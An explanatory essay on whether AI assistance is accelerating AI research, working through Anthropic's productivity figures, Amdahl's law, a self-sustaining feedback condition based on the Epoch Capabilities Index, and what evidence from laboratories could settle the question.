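Anthropic's figures are smaller for measures that are closer to actual progress. Its engineers merged eight times as much code, and its researchers thought they produced four times as much. But in September 2026 the company reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, though a pace 50% faster than before would be consistent with that. Anthropic has found that some of the gains are lost in code review, because people have to check what Claude writes and they do this more slowly than Claude writes it.

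Economists have measured a similar loss among programmers elsewhere. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. By Amdahl's law, these two percentages are consistent if writing code was a little over a third of the work needed to produce a release and the rest, such as deciding what to build and testing it, did not speed up. This estimate is rough because 180% is the top of a range.

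AI research differs from most software development in ways that could make the loss larger or smaller. Experiments take up much of the time, and writing code faster doesn't shorten them. But Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that brilliant new ideas come years apart. If so, agents can already do much of the work that produces progress, and even researchers who only set directions could direct far more of it.

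Ramez Naam doubts that agents have become much better at real research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he interprets OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat. That interpretation fits the results at an 80% success rate but not those at 50%. If he is right, the feedback is weak, because it depends on each generation of AI being a better researcher than the last. But many experiments are easy to check and repeat, so gains at the 50% rate can still speed up research.

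Anthropic's September finding may also be out of date. Zvi Mowshowitz interprets METR's October assessment of the company as showing that the speed-up of research is ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already contributes enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They avoid the more popular term "recursive self-improvement" because some people use it for any AI that helps improve AI, while others, including Anthropic, use it only for AI that builds its successor without human help.

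In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × rise in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research, Forethought's r, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the numbers of researchers and chips have all roughly tripled each year. The last factor is about 6.5, where one unit of algorithmic progress is an increase in efficiency by a factor of e (about 2.7). The middle factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

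Nobody has measured that figure directly, so Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate. Their baseline was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and they assumed that AI gave engineers no clear advantage at that time. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If engineers are now four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey suggests, each point raised productivity by about 9%. To meet the condition, engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive.

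At 9% a point, the product comes to about 0.56. Suppose a laboratory hires enough people to raise its research effort by 10%. The better algorithms that result make its AI more useful, which adds another 5.6%, then 3.2%, and so on. The additions shrink each time, and the total approaches about 23%. So feedback too weak to be self-sustaining can still more than double the effect of the laboratory's other work. If the product were 1 or more, the additions would not shrink.

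The conclusion is sensitive to several inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that all algorithmic progress together amounts to tenfold a year instead of threefold. They also list a METR survey in which technical workers put their productivity gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times, and an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Putting these into the formula one at a time gives:

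| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Gain estimated per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| AI makes engineers only twice as productive | 15% | 4% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of costs | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% |

The second and last rows would meet the condition. The second is less alarming than it looks, because research effort may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. The last row is harder to dismiss. AI gave researchers little help until recently, so the average over 16 points probably understates the value of the latest ones. But the fourth row corrects for the fact that a researcher who works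 four times as fast does not get four times as many chips for experiments. With that correction, even a gain concentrated in the last eight points would be worth only about 6% a point.

The feedback was probably too weak to sustain itself in 2026, but it was getting stronger. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

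Even feedback that passed the threshold might not last, because AI may be much better at improving some algorithms than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using part of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process needs almost no computing, the other accounts for nearly all of the total, and further improvements to the first make almost no difference. Progress would then come in a spurt and stall until AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts more where results are easy to check, as when making existing code run faster, than in the design of new kinds of model.

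A spurt in AI progress could also be real but limited to research tasks that a computer can score, leaving most work unchanged. Trends in the ECI and in METR's original tasks would then overstate AI's effect on the rest of the economy.

### A higher level or a rising rate

AI can help a laboratory get more done without permanently changing its rate of progress. Suppose AI doubles the laboratory's research effort once and then raises it no further. With a return to research of 1, the laboratory's algorithms end up twice as efficient as they would have been. If efficiency normally triples each year, the laboratory is then about seven and a half months ahead. Progress is faster while the lead builds up and then returns to its old rate, so a forecaster should make the predicted date seven and a half months earlier and keep the old doubling time.

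The rate stays higher only if AI's contribution keeps growing. To double the old rate on a log scale, so that algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, AI would have to triple research effort every year, on top of the usual growth in staff and chips. The fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey built up over about 13 months, which would be more than enough if it applied to all the inputs to research. If it applied to only a third of them, research effort rose by a factor of about 1.6, and algorithms would improve about 4.6-fold a year. That rate is about 40% higher than before, which is consistent with Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling.

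Such a change would be hard to see in measures of capability, because they also depend on training compute, which grew about 3.6-fold a year anyway. Using the 6.5 from Cunningham and colleagues, the ECI would rise by about 15 points a year if algorithms improved threefold, with no speedup from AI, and by about 18 if they improved 4.6-fold, with research going 40% faster. The best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, but would have risen by 18 a year if Astra had scored two or three points higher. The index therefore can't yet show which of the two cases is right.

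The increase in the index's growth rate in 2024 is not good evidence that AI researchers are changing the pace either. It began about ten months before Anthropic released Claude Code, when AI still wrote only a few per cent of the company's code. Training models to reason explains the increase better. METR's doubling time has also stayed near four months since it fell.

Early in 2026 new models came out so quickly that many people suspected AI progress was accelerating. Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by less than three months, and Mythos Preview came about two months later. Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and Anthropic might have achieved it through an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat.

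Showing that the growth rate is rising would require doubling times that keep getting shorter over several generations of models, on the same tests, while training compute grows no faster than before. The compute needed for a fixed level of performance would also have to fall by a larger factor each year, for example threefold, then fivefold, then ninefold. More code, more agents or a larger share of work led by AI would not be enough, because all of these can rise while progress continues at the same rate. A tripling in the growth rate of effective compute would be obvious in the data. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance of this happening by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

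Forecasters could learn sooner from an experiment inside an AI laboratory. If a company randomly gave some teams its newest model and others the previous one, it could measure how much more research each ECI point produces and compare that with 15%. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a much easier step, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, experiments are already the bottleneck, and faster AI researchers would mostly have to wait for computing.

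Only the companies can collect most of this evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, notes that the public depends almost entirely on what the companies choose to release, and that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. The most useful missing figures are how fast each company's algorithms improve and how it divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI agents.
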